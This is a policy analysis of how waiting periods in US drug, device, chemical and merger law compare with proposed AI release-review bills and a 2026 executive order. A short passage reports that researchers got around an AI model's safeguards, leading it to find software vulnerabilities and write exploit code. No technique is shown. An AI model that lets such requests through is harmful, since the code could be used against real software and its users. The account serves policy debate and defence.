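Companies may still complete a merger when the waiting period ends, despite nearly five decades of changing governments, a surge in filings and a four-year suspension of early termination. This could be because the agency has to sue to stop a deal, gets only one extension, and contests few filings. The other laws, as they stood before Congress changed them, provide a rough test of this explanation.

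| Law | Could the agency stop a company without a court? | Limit on the wait | Does silence still permit the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 | Yes, after offering a hearing | 180 days, but a resubmission started a new count | No, since 1962 |
| Devices, 1976 | Yes, by finding the device not equivalent | 90 days, but data requests could restart the count | No, since 1990 |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Often not, if the company objected | 180 days, unless the company agreed to more | No, since 2016 |
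| Mergers, 1976 | No | One second request, then 30 days after compliance | Yes |

The low rate of contested filings explains the least about whether a waiting period becomes an approval requirement. The merger agencies issue second requests in about 2% of eligible deals. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA found only 1% to 4% of device notices not equivalent in any year from 1976 to 2009, yet device makers still lost the right to proceed by default. Whether the agency has to answer uncontested filings seems to matter more. Merger officials can leave nearly all of theirs unanswered, so a staff shortage does not create a backlog.

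Requiring the agency to sue is a better safeguard against a waiting period becoming an approval requirement. An agency that must persuade a judge cannot refuse on doubt alone, and companies know this. The FDA could reject drugs and devices on its own, and within a few years companies could no longer treat its silence as permission in practice. The chemicals law gave companies more protection, and its default of letting them proceed if the agency did not act lasted for 40 years. But Congress eventually abolished that default, so requiring the agency to go to court seems to protect against gradual erosion by the agency but not against a new statute.

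Merger staff can extend a review only once, and if they think a company's response is inadequate, they need a court order to prolong the wait. Kelsey needed no court order to prolong the FDA's review of thalidomide. If the 1938 law had let a judge decide whether the thalidomide file was complete, the company might well have won, since in early 1961 the FDA's case rested on weak studies and a letter in a journal.

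Other reasons probably matter as much. Most merging companies deal with the antitrust agencies only occasionally, whereas a drug or chemical company needs the same regulator's goodwill for its next product. Shoppers don't ask whether a merger had clearance, and lenders are usually satisfied if the waiting period has expired. Bad mergers also tend to cause slightly higher prices or slightly worse service, which seldom makes headlines, and it is hard to imagine one causing a disaster like thalidomide.

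Congress could also change the default. A 2022 bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mondaire Jones would have let the agencies reject mergers without a court order, but it did not pass.

AI releases resemble drugs more than mergers on most of these points. The leading developers would file with the same agency several times a year. Their models reach the public through a few large cloud companies and app stores, which could demand clearance. A single serious attack using a newly released model would be very visible. A waiting period for AI would therefore need stronger protection for its default than merger law has.

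### The case for approval

Many people would regard the loss of the default as progress. A company that can proceed unless the regulator objects gains little by supplying evidence that might raise questions, but if it needs approval, every gap in the evidence delays its product. Kelsey was shocked by the quality of the trials she saw in 1960, and she credited the 1962 law with much of the later improvement. The FDA also reviewed drugs that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when the law did not require companies to show that their drugs worked. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective for their claimed uses.

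Congress could have required proof of effectiveness and kept the 60-day limit, but the FDA's silence after 60 days would have been weak evidence that anyone had read a long application. Thalidomide's application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book. By the time Kelsey gave her oral history, applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes or more.

The argument for requiring approval of chemicals is that nobody can reverse the exposure. Once a persistent chemical is in rivers and people's blood, an order to stop making it does not remove it. Workers and neighbors also cannot judge the risk for themselves. On this view, the EPA should respond to its backlog by hiring more reviewers, and returning to the old default would shift the burden of delay from manufacturers to the public.

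Approval requirements also have drawbacks. The Institute of Medicine concludes that the drug law's requirement of detailed review and affirmative approval has led to long and expensive development. The 1976 chemicals law left some 62,000 existing substances on the market without review, so delaying a new chemical protects people from any hazards it has but also prolongs the use of the older one it would replace. The EPA's figures on late reviews cannot show which effect is larger.

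Medical devices are the weakest argument for requiring approval, because the company has to wait for a decision that is poor evidence of safety. The FDA decides whether a new device is as safe and effective as an older one, which it may never have examined closely. Of the moderate- and high-risk devices with new technological features that it assessed from 2005 to 2007, 99.5% passed. Former FDA officials Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, defend the program as reasonable regulation by an agency without the money to do more. They mention that the FDA had cleared 547 notices for surgical mesh without making performance standards for it a priority. In 2019, after thousands of women had reported injuries, the FDA ordered companies to stop selling mesh for one type of pelvic surgery.

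Approval therefore did the most good where Congress also specified what a company had to prove. Congress did this for drugs in 1962, but for devices it did so only for the riskiest products. A waiting period can also avoid part of the evidence problem if it pauses until the companies have produced the documents, as it does in merger law. Without a similar power, an agency reviewing AI models would be in much the same position as the EPA before 2016, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model.

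## What would the AI bills in Congress do when the waiting period ends?

Since 2024, members of Congress have written several bills that would let officials examine an advanced AI model around the time of its release. Only two set a fixed waiting period before release, and none of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

Suppose a developer gives the government everything a bill requires on March 1, 2027, and hears nothing back. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026, would let it release its model on March 22. Under a second Warner bill, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked that September, the earliest date would be April 15. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), led by Mitt Romney of Utah, has a 90-day review but would let the developer release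 on March 1. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no waiting period, so it would also allow release on March 1. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, sets no date because release depends on whether the developer is complying with a testing program.

| | Romney (S. 5616, 2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938, 2025) | Warner's 21-day bill (S. 5061, 2026) | Warner's 45-day bill (2026) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, 2026) |
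|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 training operations, and either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking | Above a threshold of computing power | Capable of seriously dangerous tasks, or modifiable to be | Frontier models (exact test not reported) | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Wait before release | None, though officials have 90 days for a review | No fixed length | 21 days | 45 days | None |
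| Extension | None, but the 90 days start only on "acceptance" of the notice | No limit on requests for material | None | Not reported | None, but emergency orders can stop a model for 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| If the agency does nothing | The developer may release | Unclear | The developer may release | Not reported | The developer may release |
| Who has to go to court | The developer, to overturn a prohibition | The government, to collect fines | The government, to collect fines | Not reported | The developer, to overturn a final order |
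| Main penalty | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Not reported | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |

Warner's 21-day bill is closest to merger review because the waiting period ends automatically. However, it has no equivalent of a second request or a lawsuit to stop the release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closest to an approval requirement. Romney's bill resembles the drug-trial rules, with a review period and a veto, but leaves the end of the period undefined.

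### Which models would count

The Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, as does California's SB 53. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also relies on computing power. A developer can calculate how much computing power its model uses before filing, much as merging companies can check whether their deal is large enough to report.

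But training keeps getting more efficient, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Under the Romney bill, the Commerce Department could only recommend a new definition to Congress, at least every two years.

Warner's 21-day bill defines frontier models by capability instead. The U.S. Senate text covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. The modification clause is useful for open-weight models, because a developer could not avoid the rule by adding safeguards that users can remove.

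It is also much harder to apply. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to test for these capabilities, but it would not have to meet until 120 days after the bill became law, and the bill sets no deadline for the tests themselves. The duty to give the government access would take effect as soon as the bill became law, so for at least the first few months developers would have to guess whether their models were covered.

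### A review without a wait, and a ban without a deadline

Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored the Romney bill, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to look at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office would design an evaluation, and each developer would run it on its own model and send in the results with a written notice. The head of the office could then open a review, and could prohibit the model's release after finding that the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks.

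The bill bars anyone from releasing a model that the office has prohibited, but not one that the office is still reviewing. On the text alone, a developer could send its notice in the morning and release the model that afternoon. The Commerce Secretary could issue regulations on timelines, which might require notice some weeks before release, but it is less certain that they could also make the developer wait for the review to finish. If the office prohibited a hosted model after 90 days, the developer would presumably have to withdraw it. If the developer had published the weights, which the bill expressly treats as a release, the prohibition would come too late for copies already downloaded.

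The office could also take longer than 90 days to decide. The 90 days start when it accepts the notice, and the bill neither defines acceptance nor sets a deadline for it. During the thalidomide review, FDA staff had similar control and restarted a 60-day clock several times by finding the file incomplete. The bill attaches no consequence to a late review either. The office has five days to announce a prohibition, counted from the end of its review and not from the 90-day limit, so a review that ended on day 130 might still support a prohibition. When Congress sets a deadline without a penalty for missing it, US courts often let the agency act late.

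If a model were prohibited, its developer could request a second review, which would take up to 90 days, and could appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have another 90. The developer would have to keep the model off the market in the meantime. A clinical hold works the same way, in that once the FDA objects, the company can no longer proceed by default.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, clearly bars release, but only for a developer that is not complying with an Energy Department testing program, and it sets no timetable for the program's work. A developer must "participate" and hand over whatever the department needs, which can include the model's weights, code and training data. The department then tests the model and gives the developer a report. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass and does not require an official to approve a release.

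The bill's effect when testing drags on depends on what "participate" means. If it means cooperating and supplying material, a developer that has done both can release the next day. If it means staying in the program until the department delivers its report, the developer has to wait for the report, however long that takes. A fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, would make most companies choose the cautious reading. They would probably ask for a letter confirming their compliance before releasing anything, and that letter would become an approval in practice, much as the FDA's letters did for medical devices. The department could also use any new request for material to put a developer out of compliance.

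The sponsors say the program is meant to collect evidence for Congress. The Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, covering options such as licensing and certification, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A temporary program is a sensible way to learn what tests can show, but the bill makes releases depend on it from the start, before anyone knows how long the tests take.

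Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, supports the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, argues that Congress needs to "get serious about federal oversight" if AI might surpass human intelligence, as its developers believe.

### Twenty-one days for the NSA

Warner's July bill would make a developer give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access would include the weights and all the software needed to run the model, so the NSA could study it without the developer's help. The developer would also have to enter the model in a registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The executive order's voluntary window is up to 30 days.

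The bill makes government access to a model mandatory, though Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the proposal as mandatory government testing. The NSA would not have to finish any particular test in the 21 days, and King & Spalding point out that a developer would not have to fix what the testers found. If the NSA discovered on day 15 that a model could break into a power grid's control systems, the agency could send the developer guidance, warn the grid's operators and look for authority to act under another law, but the developer could still release the model on day 21.

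The penalty clause makes this less clear. A developer that fails to give access on time owes at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA bases on its tests. Suppose a developer gives access on March 1 and releases the model on March 15, a week too early. On a literal reading, the fine grows each day the model is available until the NSA sends its guidance, with no end date if the NSA never sends any. If the guidance arrives on April 30, the fine covers 46 days and comes to at least $4.6 million.

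On the better reading of the clause, a developer that gave its full 21 days' notice should be safe from the fine, which applies only to someone who has broken the access rule. But a company's lawyers might worry about a sentence in a penalty provision that seems to imply every lawful model has guidance before release. They could advise waiting for the guidance, which the NSA has no deadline to issue. Guidance that is voluntary under the bill would then become a condition of release, and the 21-day limit would have little effect.

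The clause may be a drafting mistake. Elsewhere the bill refers to "commending" an enforcement action, presumably meaning "commencing", and it directs the NSA to use resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress could fix the clause by ending the fine once the NSA has had the model for 21 days.

The section on curing a violation raises a second difficulty. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to give the NSA access and withdraw the model from the market. The developer of a hosted model can do both quickly, but one that has published weights cannot withdraw the copies. That developer might also escape much of the fine, because the daily penalty applies to a model "controlled by" the violator, and the developer arguably no longer controls a model that anyone can run. The enforcement provisions therefore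 work best for hosted models, which are already easier to stop.

### The 45-day bill

On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote if nobody objects. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting.

The bill would have required developers to give an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It would also have required them to have safety plans and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored it.

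Unlike the July bill, this one would have let officials set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The government could enforce these when the wait ended, which makes what would happen then harder to predict. Roll Call's account mentions no power to refuse a release, but if the board told a developer on day 44 that its model broke a standard, few companies would release it on day 45. The bill would resemble the drug-trial rules more than merger review if the board could order a developer to stop without asking a judge.

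### Stopping a model without a waiting period

The FRONTIER Act, by California Republican Jay Obernolte, has no waiting period. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model before releasing it or at the same time, as in California. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted would count as a substantial modification and require a new report.

Large developers would also need a current registration with the Commerce Department before they could develop or release anything. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. To register, a developer would only have to file its name, offices, owners and contacts and pay a fee, although the rule resembles a licensing requirement.

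The government's power to stop a model would come from emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

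A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the Secretary makes a full written finding before it lapses, a 90-day final order can follow. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed to make a fresh finding. The Secretary can renew the final order for 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each renewal requires a fresh finding.

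These deadlines favor the developer if the Secretary does nothing. An order that isn't renewed ends, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts. A clinical hold, by contrast, continues until the FDA lifts it. But the Secretary can stop a model without a judge's approval, and the developer generally can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final. Even then, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

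The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as California's SB 53, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" risk of that kind. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might require something more urgent because the section is about emergencies. Otherwise, the Secretary could use the power against a model well before anyone had evidence of an approaching attack.

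The act's other weakness as a safeguard is timing. Without advance notice of a release, the Secretary would have to learn about a dangerous model through the bill's other reporting requirements. Large developers would submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and every developer would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A referral could come before a release, but the evaluator's regular reports are due only every six months and are not tied to model launches.

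An order would also bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them. It would cover modified versions of the model, but someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep running them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart" that now has a "big stick attached". That is about right, because the government would learn much more from the reports and audits than it knows today, and could use the emergency power to act on what it learned. For open-weight models, though, it might be able to act only after the release.

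### Whether officials or a judge should block a model

Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to give developers a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking such steps. The draft would also override state AI laws.

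When Cruz blocked Warner's bill two weeks later, he complained that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The history of merger review supports his view, since the need to persuade a judge has helped keep that waiting period from becoming an approval requirement. But a judge needs a rule to apply, which in merger law is the ban on anticompetitive deals. A duty of care could be that rule for AI, though "reasonable steps" would mean little in the first few cases, before the courts or the industry had settled what was reasonable.

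A bill could copy merger law more directly by letting the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But merger law also keeps the deal from closing while the agency prepares its case. Without a similar wait, the government might be asking a judge to block a model that people had already been using for weeks. It would also have to prove more than it does in merger cases, where it can get a preliminary injunction without proving that a disaster is about to happen.

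### The arguments in Congress

Supporters of a compulsory rule mostly argue from incentives. Schatz asked the Senate whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would hold back a model at the expense of their share price. The argument applies even if developers are honest, because one that delays a release for safety bears the whole cost and loses customers to a competitor that doesn't delay. A compulsory wait imposes the same delay on all developers, which a voluntary one cannot do.

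Hawley, a Republican, wrote in a newspaper op-ed on the day of Cruz's objection that models should undergo mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. Schatz has also argued, in an interview, that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The history of drug law gives his argument some support, since Congress passed a strict approval law only after the thalidomide scandal.

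Safety groups want more than access. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Warner's 21-day bill falls well short of these requests because it contains no safety standard. The FRONTIER Act does better on the first two, since it would have officials write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and would require outside audits. But it fails the third because it would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks.

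Cruz also objected that Congress should not legislate hastily or in a closed manner, that federal law has to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that the United States is in a race with China. The complaint about haste is fair as applied to the bill Warner wanted to pass in an afternoon, which did not have a number. It is less persuasive about AI legislation in general, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been before Cruz's own committee since September 2025. Chinese companies already have to wait for official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. A 45-day wait would still be a burden on an American developer, especially one that released several models a year, but Chinese competitors have to wait too.

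Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked with Obernolte on an earlier draft, gives a different reason for passing a law. After the administration used export controls against one developer's models in June 2026, she complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that several other legislators also saw the episode as a chance for Congress to regain control of AI policy. On this view, a developer should want a law with deadlines, because otherwise officials would use their own discretion with no deadlines.

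The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that complaint. Trahan's office says the act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. Warner's 21-day bill has no such clause, so a developer could release on day 21 only if no other part of the government objected.

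### Where the bills stand

In early September 2026, Cruz and Klobuchar were reported to be considering introducing their bill as early as the next week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By September 29 the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and praised an industry statement of principles.

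That session is now under way, and very little time remains. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Romney bill lapsed this way in January 2025, about two weeks after its introduction.

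## What happened when the US government asked for voluntary early access in 2026?

While Congress debated, the executive branch set up its own review. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models and disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate law to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw two models it had already released. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back a new model at the government's request.

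### What the order asks for

The White House order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Under the order, a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let defenders, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, find and fix weaknesses early.

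The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. If a developer gives the government access on March 1 and its partners access on March 31, the order still sets no date for releasing the model to everyone else. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could lawfully release it on any day, but a developer that wants to cooperate has no date after which it has clearly done enough.

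Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Developers cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights. A Just Security analysis pointed out that even without that clause, the president could not have imposed a permit system without a statute to support it.

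The White House canceled a planned signing of the order in May about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on planes to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Some in the industry had wanted to cut the draft's 90-day window to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version set it at 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the framework's drafters had to consult.

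Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as such an order could be. They warned that without a settled process, the government would improvise under pressure when a threat appeared. The government improvised even after the president signed the order, because the agencies had until August 1 to design the framework and the first dispute came in June.

### Two models withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards were therefore very important, and the US government and Britain's AI Security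 Institute had helped test them in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

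Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern turned out to come from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

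Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government's letter contained no technical findings to weigh against Anthropic's results.

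Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos on June 26 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Fable had been available for only three days before it went offline, and it returned on July 1 after about 19 days.

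According to MeriTalk, the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Anthropic's published commitments go far beyond the order's requests and include earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

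OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI launched it to a small group instead of the general public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government approved each of the group's roughly 20 partners, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing this severe.

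OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the launch at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also said that the model did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then, the public had waited 12 days past the planned launch, in addition to the month in which officials had previewed the model.

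### The framework nobody published

The government finished the framework on time. On August 4 it went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which accepted the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House barred attendees from scanning or photographing the document, so companies have had to rely largely on memory, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, September 2026).

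Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from an August report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. For the 30-day review, it calls for high-security storage of the models, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, rather than a single agency. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more informative but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

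The secrecy may also discourage the voluntary participation that the scheme depends on. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the meeting would not opt in because they knew too little about the terms. A small developer might not know whether officials expected to hear from it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued for it. On October 30, the government responded that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for information classified on national security grounds. But Axios' *White House finalizes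 AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that in August, when asked why the framework would stay private, a White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. Officials may have classified the text later, or it may contain classified passages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The index of withheld records lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government drew these names from confidential customer lists it had received. So officials were still approving early users more than two months after GPT-5.6's general launch.

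### Why a company would ask first

The order lets developers decline the review, but the Commerce Department's power to control exports gives them a strong reason to take part. Commerce can use that power in an afternoon without going to a judge, and anyone who willfully breaks the export rules risks up to 20 years in prison. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court, so a company would have to bring a harder case, for example that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

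Anthropic might have had such a case. It is debatable whether someone who uses a hosted model has received an export, because the model stays on the developer's computers and the user gets only its answers. A Harvard Law Review essay adds that future answers don't exist yet, and that Commerce's export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. The department might instead have put the models on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights. Still, a legally doubtful order can work well enough if complying is quicker than winning in court. A lawsuit could have taken months, and Anthropic got Fable back in under three weeks by negotiating.

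A rough calculation shows that even a modest risk of having to withdraw a model can make it worthwhile to seek officials' consent before launch. Suppose that getting consent delays a launch by 12 days, as with GPT-5.6, and that launching without it carries some chance of a 19-day withdrawal. If every lost day did the same harm, asking would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 12/19, or about 63%. But a day of withdrawal may do more harm than a day of delay, because customers may already have built products on the model. If it does five times as much, the break-even chance falls to 12/(5 × 19), or about 13%. After June 12, many executives would probably have put the risk higher than that for a model as capable as Mythos.

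Anthropic had also let the government test Fable before launch, and this did not protect it. A developer that learns from this will want someone at Commerce to say that the department has no objection, in addition to a completed test. Once developers routinely wait for that answer, the review has become de facto approval. Drug and device reviewers gained this kind of approval power through their control over filings. Here a separate power had the same effect, although the voluntary scheme itself had no power of refusal.

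The government also has commercial leverage. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal agencies can use their purchasing to impose the mandate that the order disclaims. For example, an agency could buy only models that have gone through the review. This would matter less to a developer with few government contracts, but the largest developers compete for them.

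### Licensing, or a response to one risk?

People on both the left and the right have called the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without a law from Congress. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would amount to involuntary preapproval.

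In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) writes that the important question after June 12 was whether the government had singled out Anthropic, and that the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed it had not. The suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the directive as another attempt to hurt a company they disliked. OpenAI's treatment is evidence that retaliation was not the whole explanation, but it strengthens the charge that the government was in effect licensing models, because a second developer waited for consent without being ordered to.

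The government's case is stronger than its critics usually allow. Mythos's maker described it as an unusually capable hacking tool, and Fable was the same model behind a set of filters. When officials learned that someone had got past the filters, they could not know that afternoon how much the method would let attackers do. Waiting for a full technical report might have given attackers days to copy it. The department then relaxed the restrictions in stages, starting with defenders, and ended them within three weeks. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended this as two weeks of diligent work to safeguard security and keep the United States in the lead on AI. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

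Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI has described its own limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. The framework was still unfinished in June, so officials had no agreed procedure for either model. On this view, the summer was a short learning period, and the July 31 text gave developers the regular process they had lacked.

But the emergency argument explains the first few days better than the following two weeks. The directive barred foreign engineers at Anthropic but not American criminals, which is an odd way to contain a hacking risk. It also set no date for reviewing the evidence again. And an emergency involving Fable does not explain why the government had to approve individual customers of GPT-5.6, whose maker had spent a month briefing officials.

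De facto approval fairly describes what happened to both developers that summer, but it is harder to establish whether it still describes public launches. The messages that continued into September concern partners' early access, which the order openly provides for, and don't show that any developer asked permission to release a model to everyone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis of the "de facto" licensing system on the legal site Lawfare, lists even more basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's case against the system, so the label in the title is an opponent's, but the answers would matter just as much to a supporter.

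### What a statutory waiting period would add

Merger review is a useful comparison because the government can delay a deal there too, and can stop a few.

| | Merger review | The 2026 order and framework | The June 12 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days, then up to 30 more after the companies answer a second request | Up to 30 days before partners get access, with no stated limit on the partner-only stage | None |
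| Published criteria | Dollar thresholds for filing, and a legal ban on deals that may substantially lessen competition | The test is classified and the framework unpublished | None specific to AI models |
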